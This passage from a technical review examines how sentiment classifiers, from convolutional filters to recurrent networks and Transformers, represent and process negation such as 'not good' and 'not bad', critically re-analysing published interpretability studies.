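Most of this division would occur in any network of Kim's design, because each filter can push the output in only one direction. The extra 10-unit layer allows exceptions, because a filter could raise the output through one unit and lower it through another, and which units respond can vary with the sentence. The plot shows that this rarely happens, but it does not show what any filter detects, since a filter for random words would also have a fixed sign if the later layers treated it consistently.

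### The search for "not good" and "not bad"

Dhamdhere and colleagues began with the sentence "this is not good". They looked for filters with high conductance, much of it through the words "not good", and found three. Half of the network's filters span more than four words, so their conductance for this sentence also depends on how the network fills the empty positions.

A filter that responds to "not good" in one sentence may do something else in others. To check, Dhamdhere and colleagues ran the network on about 4,000 inputs from SST and noted those where any of the three filters had a high conductance. They printed eight of these sentences. The table gives the part of each that comes closest to a negation.

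| Fragment | Contains "not" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| if not memorable | yes | negates praise |
| not particularly flattering | yes | negates praise |
| nothing if not sincere | yes | emphasises praise |
| barely give a thought | no | diminishes |
| mildly amusing | no | diminishes |
| at least a minimal appreciation | no | diminishes |
| its unsettling force | no | none, apart from the prefix "un" |
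| an engaging criminal romp | no | none |

Only three of the eight sentences contain "not", and in one of them it is part of an idiom that means "very sincere". According to the paper's caption, the filters capture negation and "diminishing", with some stray errors. The diminishing cases are fairly reasonable, since people often hear a negation as weakening an opinion. Similarly, a slot in Jacovi and colleagues' filter responds to "only" and "probably" much as it does to "not". But a filter that responds to "mildly amusing" detects, at best, weakened praise in general, which includes negated praise.

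Most of the eight sentences are also favourable, and seven contain a word or phrase of praise such as "interesting", "engaging", "brilliant" or "well spent". This is unexpected, because a "not good" filter should count towards the negative class and its strongest examples should be complaints such as "not funny". From the wording alone, the list would also fit three filters for mild praise that responded to the "good" in "this is not good". Dhamdhere and colleagues do not say which of the network's two outputs they used or whether the conductances were positive or negative, and either detail would help rule this out.

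They then repeated the search for "not bad" and printed ten sentences. Nine contain a negation cue, including "never boring", "not too pretentious", "never lethargic" and "nothing to sneeze at". "Never" occurs in four of them and "not" in one, although the search phrase contained "not". In seven sentences, the cue negates something unfavourable, as in "never fails". The sentence without a cue calls a film "slightly less successful" than its predecessor, which is another case of diminishing.

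One sentence in this list is harshly negative. The reviewer tells readers who want to see a train wreck that they "can't look away from" to "look no further". Both phrases usually occur in praise, so the filters may have learned particular expressions that reviewers use to praise things, like the "go wrong" pattern that Jacovi and colleagues found in a Yelp filter. "Never lethargic" is harder to explain this way because it is not a stock phrase. A filter could generalise to it from "never boring" if "lethargic" and "boring" have similar embeddings.

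### Do the filters specialise in negation?

Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that the network understands negation and has "dedicated filters for handling negations". The lists support this only if negation is more common in them than in SST as a whole, but Dhamdhere and colleagues give no rate for SST. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, found negations in 17% to 18% of the sentences in the two-class version of SST. If a list were drawn at random from sentences of which 18% contain a negation cue, the number of its sentences with a cue would follow a binomial distribution.

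| List | Sentences with a cue | Expected at 18% | Chance of at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 3 of 8 | 1.4 | 16% |
| "not bad" | 9 of 10 | 1.8 | 2 in a million |

The "not bad" list is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the "not good" list plausibly could be, since about one random sample in six would contain at least three negated sentences.

Counting prefixes and suffixes as negation makes little difference. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) used a cue detector that also recognises affixes and words such as "avoid", and found negation in 263 of the 872 validation sentences, or 30%. By this standard, "unsettling" and "unknown" bring the "not good" list to four out of eight, and the chance of at least four is 19%. For the "not bad" list, the chance of nine or more is still only about 1 in 7,000.

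These calculations assume that the printed sentences are a fair sample of those with high conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't give a cut-off for "high" or the number of sentences that reached it, so they may have picked the clearest examples. If they did, the "not bad" result is less impressive, and the "not good" result is worse because even the chosen examples seldom contain the phrase's defining word.

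The lists also don't show how much negation the filters miss. At a rate of 18%, about 700 of the 4,000 inputs would contain a negation cue, and the two lists together contain 12 such inputs. The filters might respond to most of the others or only to a few expressions.

If the "not bad" filters do respond to negation, they could be detecting the cue alone or the cue together with a negative word, and the evidence favours the combination. In the count by Sun, Li and Lu, about 72% of the occurrences of "not" in labelled SST phrases were in negative examples. The sentences listed for a filter that detects the cue alone should therefore be mainly complaints, but nine of the ten in the list are favourable. Such a filter should also have a high conductance for "this is not good", which would put it in both sets of filters.

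The 2018 paper does not say whether the two sets overlap. The 2019 version adds that "a different set of filters" has a high attribution for "not bad". This is evidence against a shared group of cue filters, although two different sets could still share some filters. It is also consistent with the earlier proof that no single filter can reverse polarity, and with the finding that people do not treat "not bad" as the exact opposite of "not good".

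The conference version still lacks a rate of negation for comparison, a cut-off, and an experiment that switches off the filters it names. It also omits the plot of filter signs. Dhamdhere and colleagues now state that all their claims concern importance and not interpretability, but they still present the negation filters as an example of what conductance can reveal. They suggest using the same search to collect rules for a rule-based system. One would choose a phrase, find the filters with high conductance for it, and extract other phrases for which these filters have high conductance. For "not good", this procedure would yield "mildly amusing" and "an engaging criminal romp", so someone would have to check the results by hand.

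An ablation experiment would test the claim more directly. It would switch off the filters from both searches, measure the drop in accuracy on negated and on plain sentences, and repeat this with control filters of similar total conductance. If the filters from the searches are dedicated to negation, switching them off should reduce accuracy on negated sentences more than on plain ones, and more than switching off the control filters does. The negated sentences would need careful selection, because Hossain and colleagues found that 63% of the negations in the SST-2 validation sentences do not affect the label. That leaves roughly 100 useful sentences. A small drop would still be ambiguous, because other filters might detect the same phrases. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) addresses this problem with a measure that accounts for interactions between units, and identifies 30 filters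 whose removal destroyed the accuracy of a large image classifier.

Follow-up work on conductance has concentrated on images. Shrikumar and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, and Lundstrom and colleagues tested it on photographs and pictures of clothing. Neither group repeated the search for negation filters. A replication would need to cover several training runs, because the same design can produce different classifiers. Krishna and colleagues trained Kim's network 100 times on the sentences of SST-2, changing only the random starting point, and its accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2%. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe the filters of one network, so another run might spread the processing of "not bad" across more filters or produce a clearer filter for "not good".

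## How the whole classifier handles negated sentences

A network can misclassify a negated sentence even if one of its filters detects the negation, because the output depends on all the filters. Suppose a filter for "not bad" adds 1 to the score for the positive class, and a filter for "bad" subtracts 1.5. The total for "this film is not bad" is −0.5, so the network classifies the sentence as negative. Ablation, or switching off the first filter, would lower the total to −1.5. This would correctly show that the filter helps handle negation, although the network gets the sentence wrong either way.

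The "not bad" filters that Dhamdhere and colleagues found therefore do not show how often their network classifies negated sentences correctly. Measuring that requires testing the whole model, commonly with minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in a negation cue, such as "I like it" and "I don't like it".

### Heat maps of sentence pairs

Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, compared such pairs in a network with 100 filters of width 1, trained on SST. They drew each sentence as a row of 100 coloured cells, one for each filter's pooled score. One pair differed only in the word "not", and another had "boring" in place of "interesting". In both pairs some values reversed, which Koupaee and Wang take as a sign that the network captures negation and contrast.

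The reversal is weaker evidence for "not" than it looks. Let $g_r(w)$ be the output of filter $r$ for the word $w$, and $\hat{c}_r(S)$ its pooled score for the sentence $S$. Since each filter sees one word at a time, adding "not" to the sentence changes the pooled score to

$$\max\{\hat{c}_r(S),\; g_r(\text{not})\}.$$

If a filter's highest output is −0.4 without "not" and its output for "not" is 0.7, adding "not" changes the cell from −0.4 to 0.7. The cell would also be 0.7 if the sentence said "boring" instead of "interesting", as long as neither word scores higher than "not". The reversal shows that "not" has the highest score in that filter, but it doesn't show that "not" changed the effect of another word.

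Adding a word also can't lower any pooled score. Koupaee and Wang observe that the negative sentences have the stronger values, but for the pair with "not", pooling alone could explain this.

A better test would add "not" to both a favourable and an unfavourable sentence. If $u_r$ is the weight of filter $r$ towards the positive class, "not" changes the total by

$$\sum_r u_r \max\{0,\; g_r(\text{not}) - \hat{c}_r(S)\}.$$

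Polarity reverses only if this sum is negative for "good" and positive for "bad". The earlier example with three one-word filters showed that this is possible, but a single pair of sentences is not enough to establish that it happens.

The heat maps follow a method from *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to recurrent networks. These networks read a sentence word by word and update a vector after each word. A reversal is more informative in these networks because the values can rise or fall and each update depends on the preceding words. Negation reversed some of the vector's 60 values, though Li and colleagues found the patterns less clear than those for intensifiers such as "incredibly".

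Li and colleagues also plotted phrases, with similar vectors close together. "Not good" and "not nice" appeared among the negative words, and "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. They see this as a sign that their networks learned a real asymmetry of language, in which "not bad" is weaker than "good". The plot also fits a simpler explanation, that the networks treat "not" as one more negative word, as the convolutional networks of Sun and colleagues did. If the simpler explanation is right, "not bad" should be more negative than "bad" rather than less.

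### Errors of the one-word network

Koupaee and Wang's network classified 93.2% of the test sentences correctly on the two-class task. This is surprisingly high for one-word filters with embeddings trained from scratch, and six points above Kim's network, which had wider filters and pre-trained embeddings.

The training data may explain the difference. Koupaee and Wang trained on 117,220 items, whereas Krishna and colleagues' phrase-level training set for the same task has 76,961. For the five-step task, Koupaee and Wang's training set has 236,076 items, more than the 215,154 labelled phrases in the entire treebank. Unless that set contains many repeats, it probably includes phrases from the test sentences, in which case the network had already learned the labels of parts of those sentences.

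Two of the network's errors involve negation. One is on the sentence "no number of fantastic sets, extras, costumes and spectacular locales can disguise the emptiness". A one-word filter can respond to "no", "fantastic" or "emptiness", but it cannot detect how they are related. Kim's filters are wider, but still too narrow to cover both "no" and "disguise".

The other error involves word order. The network classified both "It isn't great." and "Isn't it great?" as negative, but only the first is negative. The two sentences contain the same words, so their pooled scores can differ only because of the punctuation mark. A filter of width 3 could distinguish them by responding to "is n't it". Koupaee and Wang expect wider filters to improve accuracy but not to eliminate such failures.

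They sorted the errors, 6.8% of the test sentences or about 119, into five groups that can overlap.

| Group | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | "this film is canned tuna" | the opinion is not in the literal meaning of the words |
| Ignoring the flow | "Isn't it great?" | the opinion depends on order or on relations between words |
| Several concepts | "A resonant tale of racism, revenge and retribution" | the negative words describe the plot |
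| Imbalanced word contributions | "A very average science fiction film" | the network treats "science" as positive |
| Other | none given | includes apparently wrong labels |

Metaphor accounts for about 40% of the errors. The analysis puts both negation errors in the group "ignoring the flow", along with sentences in which the opinion changes over time, so it doesn't show how many errors negation causes.

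### Interactions between "not" and "bad"

An attribution method such as integrated gradients gives "not" and "bad" one number each, which doesn't show whether one word changed the effect of the other. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, measure this by applying integrated gradients twice. The contribution of input $i$ is itself a function of all the inputs, so the method can divide that contribution among the inputs as well. For two different inputs $i$ and $j$, the result is

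$$\Gamma_{i,j}(x) = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j') \int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 \alpha\beta \, F_{ij}(\alpha\beta) \, d\alpha \, d\beta .$$

Here $F_{ij}(t)$ is the second derivative of the output $F$ with respect to $x_i$ and $x_j$, evaluated a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. It measures how much the effect of $x_i$ changes as $x_j$ changes, so it is zero if $F$ is a sum of functions that each depend on only one input. All the interactions and the main effects $\Gamma_{i,i}$ add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. For a pair of words, Janizek and colleagues add up the interactions between the numbers in one word's embedding and those in the other's.

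The following three scores for the positive class are invented. In each, $n$ is 1 if the text contains "not", $b$ is 1 if it contains "bad", and the baseline is zero.

| Score | "not" alone | "bad" alone | "not bad" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-n - b$ | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| $-n - b + nb$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| $-b + 2nb$ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, "not" reverses the effect of "bad". Integrated gradients would assign 1 to "not" and 0 to "bad", as if "bad" had no effect. The interaction measure gives "bad" a main effect of −0.5 and the pair a positive interaction.

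But the interaction is also positive in the middle row, where "not" is just another negative word and the score cannot fall below −1. Janizek and colleagues found this saturation effect in DistilBERT, a small Transformer encoder that they fine-tuned on SST. The model classified "a bad movie" as negative with 99.81% confidence, and adding three more negative adjectives raised its confidence only to 99.84%. The adjectives interacted positively with one another because each mattered less when the others were present. A positive interaction between "not" and "bad" is therefore evidence of negation only if the model also classifies the phrase correctly.

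DistilBERT correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network classified the same sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence. Its main interactions were negative, between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". Janizek and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network does not fully capture the interaction between negation words and negative adjectives.

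This counts against any general claim that convolutional networks handle negation correctly, but the network was a weak example. It had 32 filters of width 3 and 32 of width 8, and its accuracy on the validation sentences was 82%, compared with 90.7% for DistilBERT. The network's embeddings had only 32 dimensions and started out random, and it trained for two passes through the data. DistilBERT was pretrained on a large collection of text before it was trained on film reviews. The network of Dhamdhere and colleagues had 256 filters, so it may well contain "not bad" filters that this one lacks.

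Filter width cannot explain the error, because the wider filters cover the whole five-word sentence. The comparison uses only one sentence, so it doesn't measure either model's error rate.

The interaction values for the convolutional network also need some caution. The measure uses second derivatives, which are zero on each linear piece of a network with rectified linear units, so Janizek and colleagues replace these units with a smooth approximation after training. In tests on artificial data with known interactions, their measure ranked the interactions for individual inputs almost perfectly when the interactions were products (a correlation of 0.991), but much less well when they were maxima and minima (0.313). The weaker result matters here because a text CNN relies on maxima. The network's wrong prediction for "this movie was not bad" can be seen without the interaction values.

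### Accuracy on negated sentences

Krishna and colleagues provide the best controlled figures for Kim's network. They averaged its accuracy on SST-2 over 100 training runs, both with and without embeddings from ELMo, a recurrent network whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. They report results for all the test sentences, for those in which "but" joins two contrasting parts, and for those with either such a "but" or a negation. Subtracting one group from another gives the figures for the second and third rows of the table.

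| Test sentences | Number | Kim's network | With ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with "but", negated or not | 210 | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| Negation without such a "but" | 237 | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| Neither | 1,374 | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| All | 1,821 | 86.0% | 88.9% |

Kim's network misclassifies 18.6% of the sentences that contain a negation and no contrasting "but", compared with 12.1% of the plain ones. It can classify some negated sentences correctly without handling the negation, because many negations in SST don't affect the label.

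With Kim's filters, ELMo's contextual embeddings raise accuracy by 6.5 points on the negated sentences but only 1.5 points on the plain ones, so the embeddings probably handle some of the negation before any filter applies. ELMo was also trained on far more text than SST contains, which may account for part of the gain.

Part of the network's difficulty is that some of the sentences are ambiguous. Krishna and colleagues had nine people rate each of the 447 sentences with a "but" or a negation as negative, neutral or positive, and the raters often disagreed. For example, four people rated a sentence beginning "not everything works, but the average is higher" as positive, two as negative and three as neutral. On the 213 sentences with the clearest ratings, Kim's network reached 87.6% accuracy and the ELMo version 93.1%. There is no similar selection of clear sentences without a "but" or a negation,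 so the ratings don't show how much of the accuracy gap between the two groups is due to ambiguity.

Researchers have also tried giving the network an explicit rule. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, used the rule that a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the sentiment of B. During training, their method shifts the network's predictions towards the rule, and the network learns to match both these shifted predictions (the "teacher") and the true labels. The same shift can be applied to the finished network's predictions.

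Krishna and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times and found that learning from the teacher put little of the rule into the network's weights. It raised accuracy on the "but" sentences only from 80.3% to 82.2%, whereas applying the shift to the finished network raised it to 89.6%.

Hu and colleagues gave their sentiment network a rule for "but" and no rule for negation. A negation rule would be harder to write because it would have to determine which words the negation cue affects and how much it shifts each opinion, whereas the "but" rule only has to find the second clause.

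### Negation tests of later models

A classifier with high overall accuracy can still fail severely on particular kinds of negation. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Beyond Accuracy* with sentences generated from templates. They tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as well as BERT and RoBERTa, another Transformer encoder. They had fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, where the two models reached 92.7% and 94.8% accuracy. The table shows the percentage of sentences each model got wrong. For negated criticism, either a positive or a neutral answer counted as correct.

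| Example | Commercial services | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 2.8–15.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8–54.2 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 90.4–100 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4–100 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 81.6–96.8 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

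BERT made no errors on simple sentences without negation, but it failed on 74% of sentences in which other words separate the negation cue from the praise. Its errors increased with sentence complexity, even though a Transformer can relate words at any distance.

Reviewers rarely write such sentences, and Ribeiro and colleagues used sentences about airlines to test models trained on film reviews. The failure rates therefore overestimate how often negation causes errors in ordinary reviews, but they show that a model can handle "not poor" without having a general way to apply negation. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that, in eight datasets for various language tasks, Transformers did substantially worse on examples with negation, especially where the negation mattered to the answer.

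Negation now seems to cause few outright reversals when large language models judge film reviews. In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classify 150,030 phrases and sentences from SST. It gave the opposite judgement to the human one in 2,735 cases, or 1.8%. They examined 457 of these and attributed six to double negation, compared with 30 to sarcasm and 72 to contradictory wording. They had no category for simple negation, so errors on phrases like "not good" could be among the 103 they labelled "other".

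Some of these disagreements reflect doubtful labels. The annotators gave "Never seems hopelessly juvenile" an average of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is slightly negative, while GPT-4o labeled it positive. They rated the fragment "Going to win any academy awards" strongly positive, and GPT-4o labeled it negative. "Any" usually follows a negation, so the fragment probably lost an "isn't" or "not" when the treebank split the sentence. Messerschmidt and colleagues agreed with GPT-4o in 203 of the 457 cases.

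Recent models do worse with negation when answering factual questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases after a negation was added, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". These rates don't carry over to sentiment, where a model chooses between two or three classes and has many other clues.

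*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) measures a model's sensitivity to negation separately from its accuracy. Given pairs of prompts with and without a negation, most models almost always answered the plain version correctly, but all did significantly worse on the negated one. The sensitivity measure showed that the negation consistently affected the models internally, but often too weakly to change the answer.

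## Single units and negation in other language models

A text CNN takes each filter's maximum separately before combining the results, so the filter is a natural part to study. In recurrent networks and Transformers, units take other units' outputs as input, and information about negation may be encoded in a pattern across thousands of them. Research on these networks helps show whether negation units are specific to CNNs and whether a single unit is the right thing to interpret.

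### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single unit for sentiment came from a network trained without sentiment labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read each review one byte (roughly one character) at a time and was trained only to predict the next byte. They then trained a simple linear classifier on labelled sentences, using the final values of all 4,096 units as input. It classified 91.8% of the SST-2 test sentences correctly, compared with 88.1% for Kim's best network.

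One unit tracks sentiment closely. On the long film reviews of IMDB, its final values form two separate clusters, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A cut-off on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. When they held the unit at +1 during text generation, the network generated mostly praise, and when they held it at −1, mostly complaints. The control was incomplete, since one of the complaints opens with "Great little item".

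In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest tested how much classification depends on this unit. They used the same network but trained a new classifier for each set of units.

| Units given to the classifier | SST-2 | MR | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
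| The sentiment unit only | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowers accuracy by less than one point on three datasets and slightly raises it on SST-2. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST-2, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of these classifiers were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone.

Comparing 100 units with one favours the larger group. Suppose a text's sentiment is +1 or −1, and each unit's value is the sentiment plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4. The sign of one unit is right about 60% of the time. Averaging 100 units cuts the noise's standard deviation to 0.4, and the sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time. The random sets therefore show that information about sentiment is widespread in the network, but not that the sentiment unit is ordinary. Donnelly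 and Roegiest found other single units that predict sentiment about as well, which is better evidence that the sentiment unit isn't unique.

They also found that the network's final values depend heavily on the end of the text. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every SST-2 test sentence cut the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units from 91.8% to 52.2%. Because one added word can change these values so much, they are a poor record of how the opinions in a sentence combine.

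### Carrying information and being needed

A unit carries information about sentiment if its value predicts the sentiment. The model depends on the unit if removing it makes the output worse. Three invented networks illustrate that a unit can have either property without the other. Let $s$ be +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, and let $r$ be +1 or −1 at random, independently of $s$.

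| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Unit 1 alone predicts $s$ | Output with unit 1 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 0 | sum of the units | yes | 0, no decision |
| $s$ | $s$ | sum of the units | yes | $s$, still correct |
| $r$ | $rs$ | product of the units | no | 0, no decision |

The last row resembles negation. If $r$ is −1 when the phrase contains "not" and $rs$ is the polarity of the adjective, their product for "not bad" is (−1) × (−1) = 1. When negated and plain phrases are equally often positive, the unit for "not" does not predict sentiment by itself, so a search for units that predict sentiment would miss it, even though the network cannot compute the sentiment without it.

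The two studies of the sentiment neuron are compatible because they test different properties. Holding the unit at a fixed value changed the generated text, so the unit influences the network's output. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier after each removal, so their test shows that other units carry enough information to replace this one. It does not measure how much removing the unit would harm a classifier that already relies on it, or the network's own predictions. The distinction also applies to the filters that Dhamdhere and colleagues found for "not good" and "not bad", since nobody has switched them off.

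### Recurrent networks and the word after "not"

Recurrent networks can reverse polarity by changing how they process the next word. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied this in a GRU, a recurrent network with "gates" that control how much each word changes the stored values. The network, trained on Yelp reviews, stores its running estimate of a review's sentiment as a position along a line in the space of all its units' values. Words like "good" and "bad" move this position in opposite directions.

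Movement along the line only adds up opinion words, so it doesn't depend on their order. But when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of the test reviews, accuracy fell by about four points, nearly to the level of a classifier that counts words. The accuracy lost by shuffling comes from movement away from the line. "Not" pushes the network's state $\mathbf{h}$ off the line, which changes the effect of the words that follow.

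If $\mathbf{w}$ is the weight vector of the output, a word with input vector $\mathbf{x}$ changes the verdict by approximately $\mathbf{w}^T \mathbf{J}(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{x}$. The matrix $\mathbf{J}(\mathbf{h})$ contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the input, and it depends on the current state. Writing $\mathbf{h}^*$ for a state on the line and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{not}}$ for the state just after "not", the effect of "not" on the next word is

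$$\mathbf{w}^T\left[\mathbf{J}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{not}}) - \mathbf{J}(\mathbf{h}^*)\right]\mathbf{x}.$$

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo calculated this quantity for 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words. It is close to zero after "the". After "extremely", positive words count as more positive and negative words as more negative. After "not", positive words become less positive and negative words less negative. The shift "not" causes therefore depends on the word that follows, whereas in a convolutional filter "not" adds the same slot score whatever comes next.

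The network has no single unit for negation. Among the 10,000 most common words, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo selected those that changed $\mathbf{J}$ most, including "not", "never" and "definitely" but also "two" and "poisoning". Two directions account for 96.2% of the variation in the states these words produce. In the plane of these two directions, negation cues lie on one side and intensifiers on the other. When they removed this plane from the state at every step, the network stopped adjusting for modifiers but still added up the sentiment of unmodified words.

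The effect of a modifier fades gradually rather than ending abruptly like a filter's window. The average time constants, the distances at which 37% of the effect remains, are 2.6 and 4.3 words in the two directions. With the longer one, about 10% remains after ten words. These figures come from modifiers followed by blank padding, so in a real sentence a word such as "but" might end the effect sooner. Fading by itself does not follow the grammatical scope of the negation.

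As a further check, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added fading modifiers to a word-count classifier. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. Emphasis and other effects of position contribute to this gain, so it does not measure negation alone.

Neither recurrence nor attention guarantees such a mechanism. In a simpler recurrent network without gates, the response to "awesome" barely changed after "not", and the network reached only 92.96%, less than a model using plain word counts. Sun and colleagues tested a one-layer Transformer alongside their convolutional network, and neither treated negative adjectives as less negative after "not".

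### Sentiment as a direction

The line in the GRU is a direction, a weighted combination of units. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector of the units' values and $\mathbf{d}$ is a vector of length 1, the value of $\mathbf{h}$ along the direction is $\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{h}$. A single unit is the special case in which $\mathbf{d}$ has one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, looked for such a direction in Transformers that predict the next word. In one version of the method, they sorted the model's vectors for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into two clusters and drew the direction from one cluster's centre to the other's. To test whether the model uses a direction, they took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and exchanged only the values along it:

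$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d} + (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}')\,\mathbf{d},$$

where $\mathbf{h}'$ comes from the other text. In the model Pythia-1.4b, this reversed the preferred answer for 14.8% of SST examples with the cluster direction and 0.6% with a random one. With a direction that they had optimised for this effect on simple template sentences, the rate was 53.5%. The optimised direction reversed every template sentence, but the SST figure is more informative because the optimisation did not use SST.

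Removing the sentiment direction at every word cut accuracy on SST from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only at the commas cut accuracy to 82%, so the model collects much of a clause's sentiment at its punctuation. Accuracy presumably started at 100% because Tigges and colleagues kept only sentences the model had classified correctly.

The direction also shows negation taking effect across layers. Tigges and colleagues followed the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." through GPT-2 Small. "Fail" and "doubt" start on the negative side and move to the positive side after a few layers, while "like" moves the opposite way. In a set of 27 similar examples, the sign changed between the first and tenth layers in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on how they calculated the direction. The sign reversed for both positive and negative words, but in this test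 they only observed the values and did not identify the components that cause the change.

An earlier version of the paper, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), reports a search for single neurons in GPT-2 Small whose output points along the sentiment direction. One such neuron activates on "hesitate" after a negation. Reviewers often write "don't hesitate" as a recommendation, so the neuron may have learned a stock phrase, much like the filter that responds to "go wrong".

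### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things with no apparent connection to each other. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that activates on both lipstick and wild boars. Another activates on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

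Such units arise easily if a network stores its features as directions. Let $a$ measure negation and $b$ measure praise, and suppose one unit holds $a + b$ and another holds $a - b$. Each unit responds to both features, so neither has a clear label. But half the sum of the two units is $a$ and half their difference is $b$, so a later layer that takes weighted sums can recover either feature. A network can even store more features than it has units if few features are active at once, although this causes some interference between them.

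This argument applies less strongly to the filters of a text CNN. The network sets negative scores to zero and takes the maximum for each filter separately, so replacing two filters with their sum and difference would change the pooled scores. This favors aligning features with individual filters during training, but one filter can still respond to several patterns, as Jacovi and colleagues found.

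Sparse autoencoders try to recover the hidden features. They approximate the list of unit values as

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{c} + \sum_f z_f\, \mathbf{d}_f ,$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_f$ is a learned direction, and the activation $z_f$ is zero for most features on any given text.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) describe the closest counterpart to the convolutional negation filters. They studied a six-layer Transformer trained on simple stories, and some of its layers multiply pairs of inputs. They found two features, which they call "not-good" and "not-bad", that activate on cues such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The not-good feature then makes words like "good" and "safe" more likely to come next, in contexts that would otherwise favour words like "bad". It therefore helps predict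 the phrase "not good", whereas a convolutional filter detects a phrase already in the text.

Pearce and colleagues read the calculation from the layer's weights. Two patterns dominate, one with a weight of 0.62 and the other with −0.66. Let $n$ be the strength of the negation cue and $m$ the strength with which the context favours negative words. If the two weights were exactly opposite, the layer would compute a multiple of

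$$(m + n)^2 - (m - n)^2 = 4mn .$$

The result is zero if either input is absent, so the feature requires both, like filter A for "not good" in the earlier worked example. But the result also changes sign when $m$ does, which no filter of Kim's design can achieve. The two-pattern approximation has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example, so it shows that a trained network can contain such a circuit but not how often this happens.

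The directions of the not-good and not-bad features have a cosine similarity of −0.975, so they are almost exact opposites. A sparse autoencoder needs two features to represent both ends of one direction because its activations cannot be negative. Pooled filter scores cannot be negative either, so the separate sets of filters that Dhamdhere and colleagues found for "not good" and "not bad" could also be the two ends of one distinction.

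### Negation in larger Transformers

A direction for negation seems to exist across languages. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight" in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each of six models, they averaged the difference between the internal vectors of the two sentences over 150 pairs. They then added or subtracted this direction while the model translated new sentences.

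Adding the direction inserted a negation in 60% to 99% of the translations, depending on the model and language, and subtracting it removed a negation in 74.5% to 100%. Random directions typically had no effect. The English direction also worked on the other three languages, though the insertion rate fell to 48% in the weakest case. Nguyen and colleagues report that a single sparse feature per model is enough to control negation in the same way.

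They multiplied the direction by 2, 4 or 6, so the change was larger than an actual "not" produces. The experiment shows that the direction can control negation, but the models may normally use other signals as well. The models had translated 44 negated Chinese sentences without a negation cue, for example with "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68.2% of them, so the direction covers more than the word "not".

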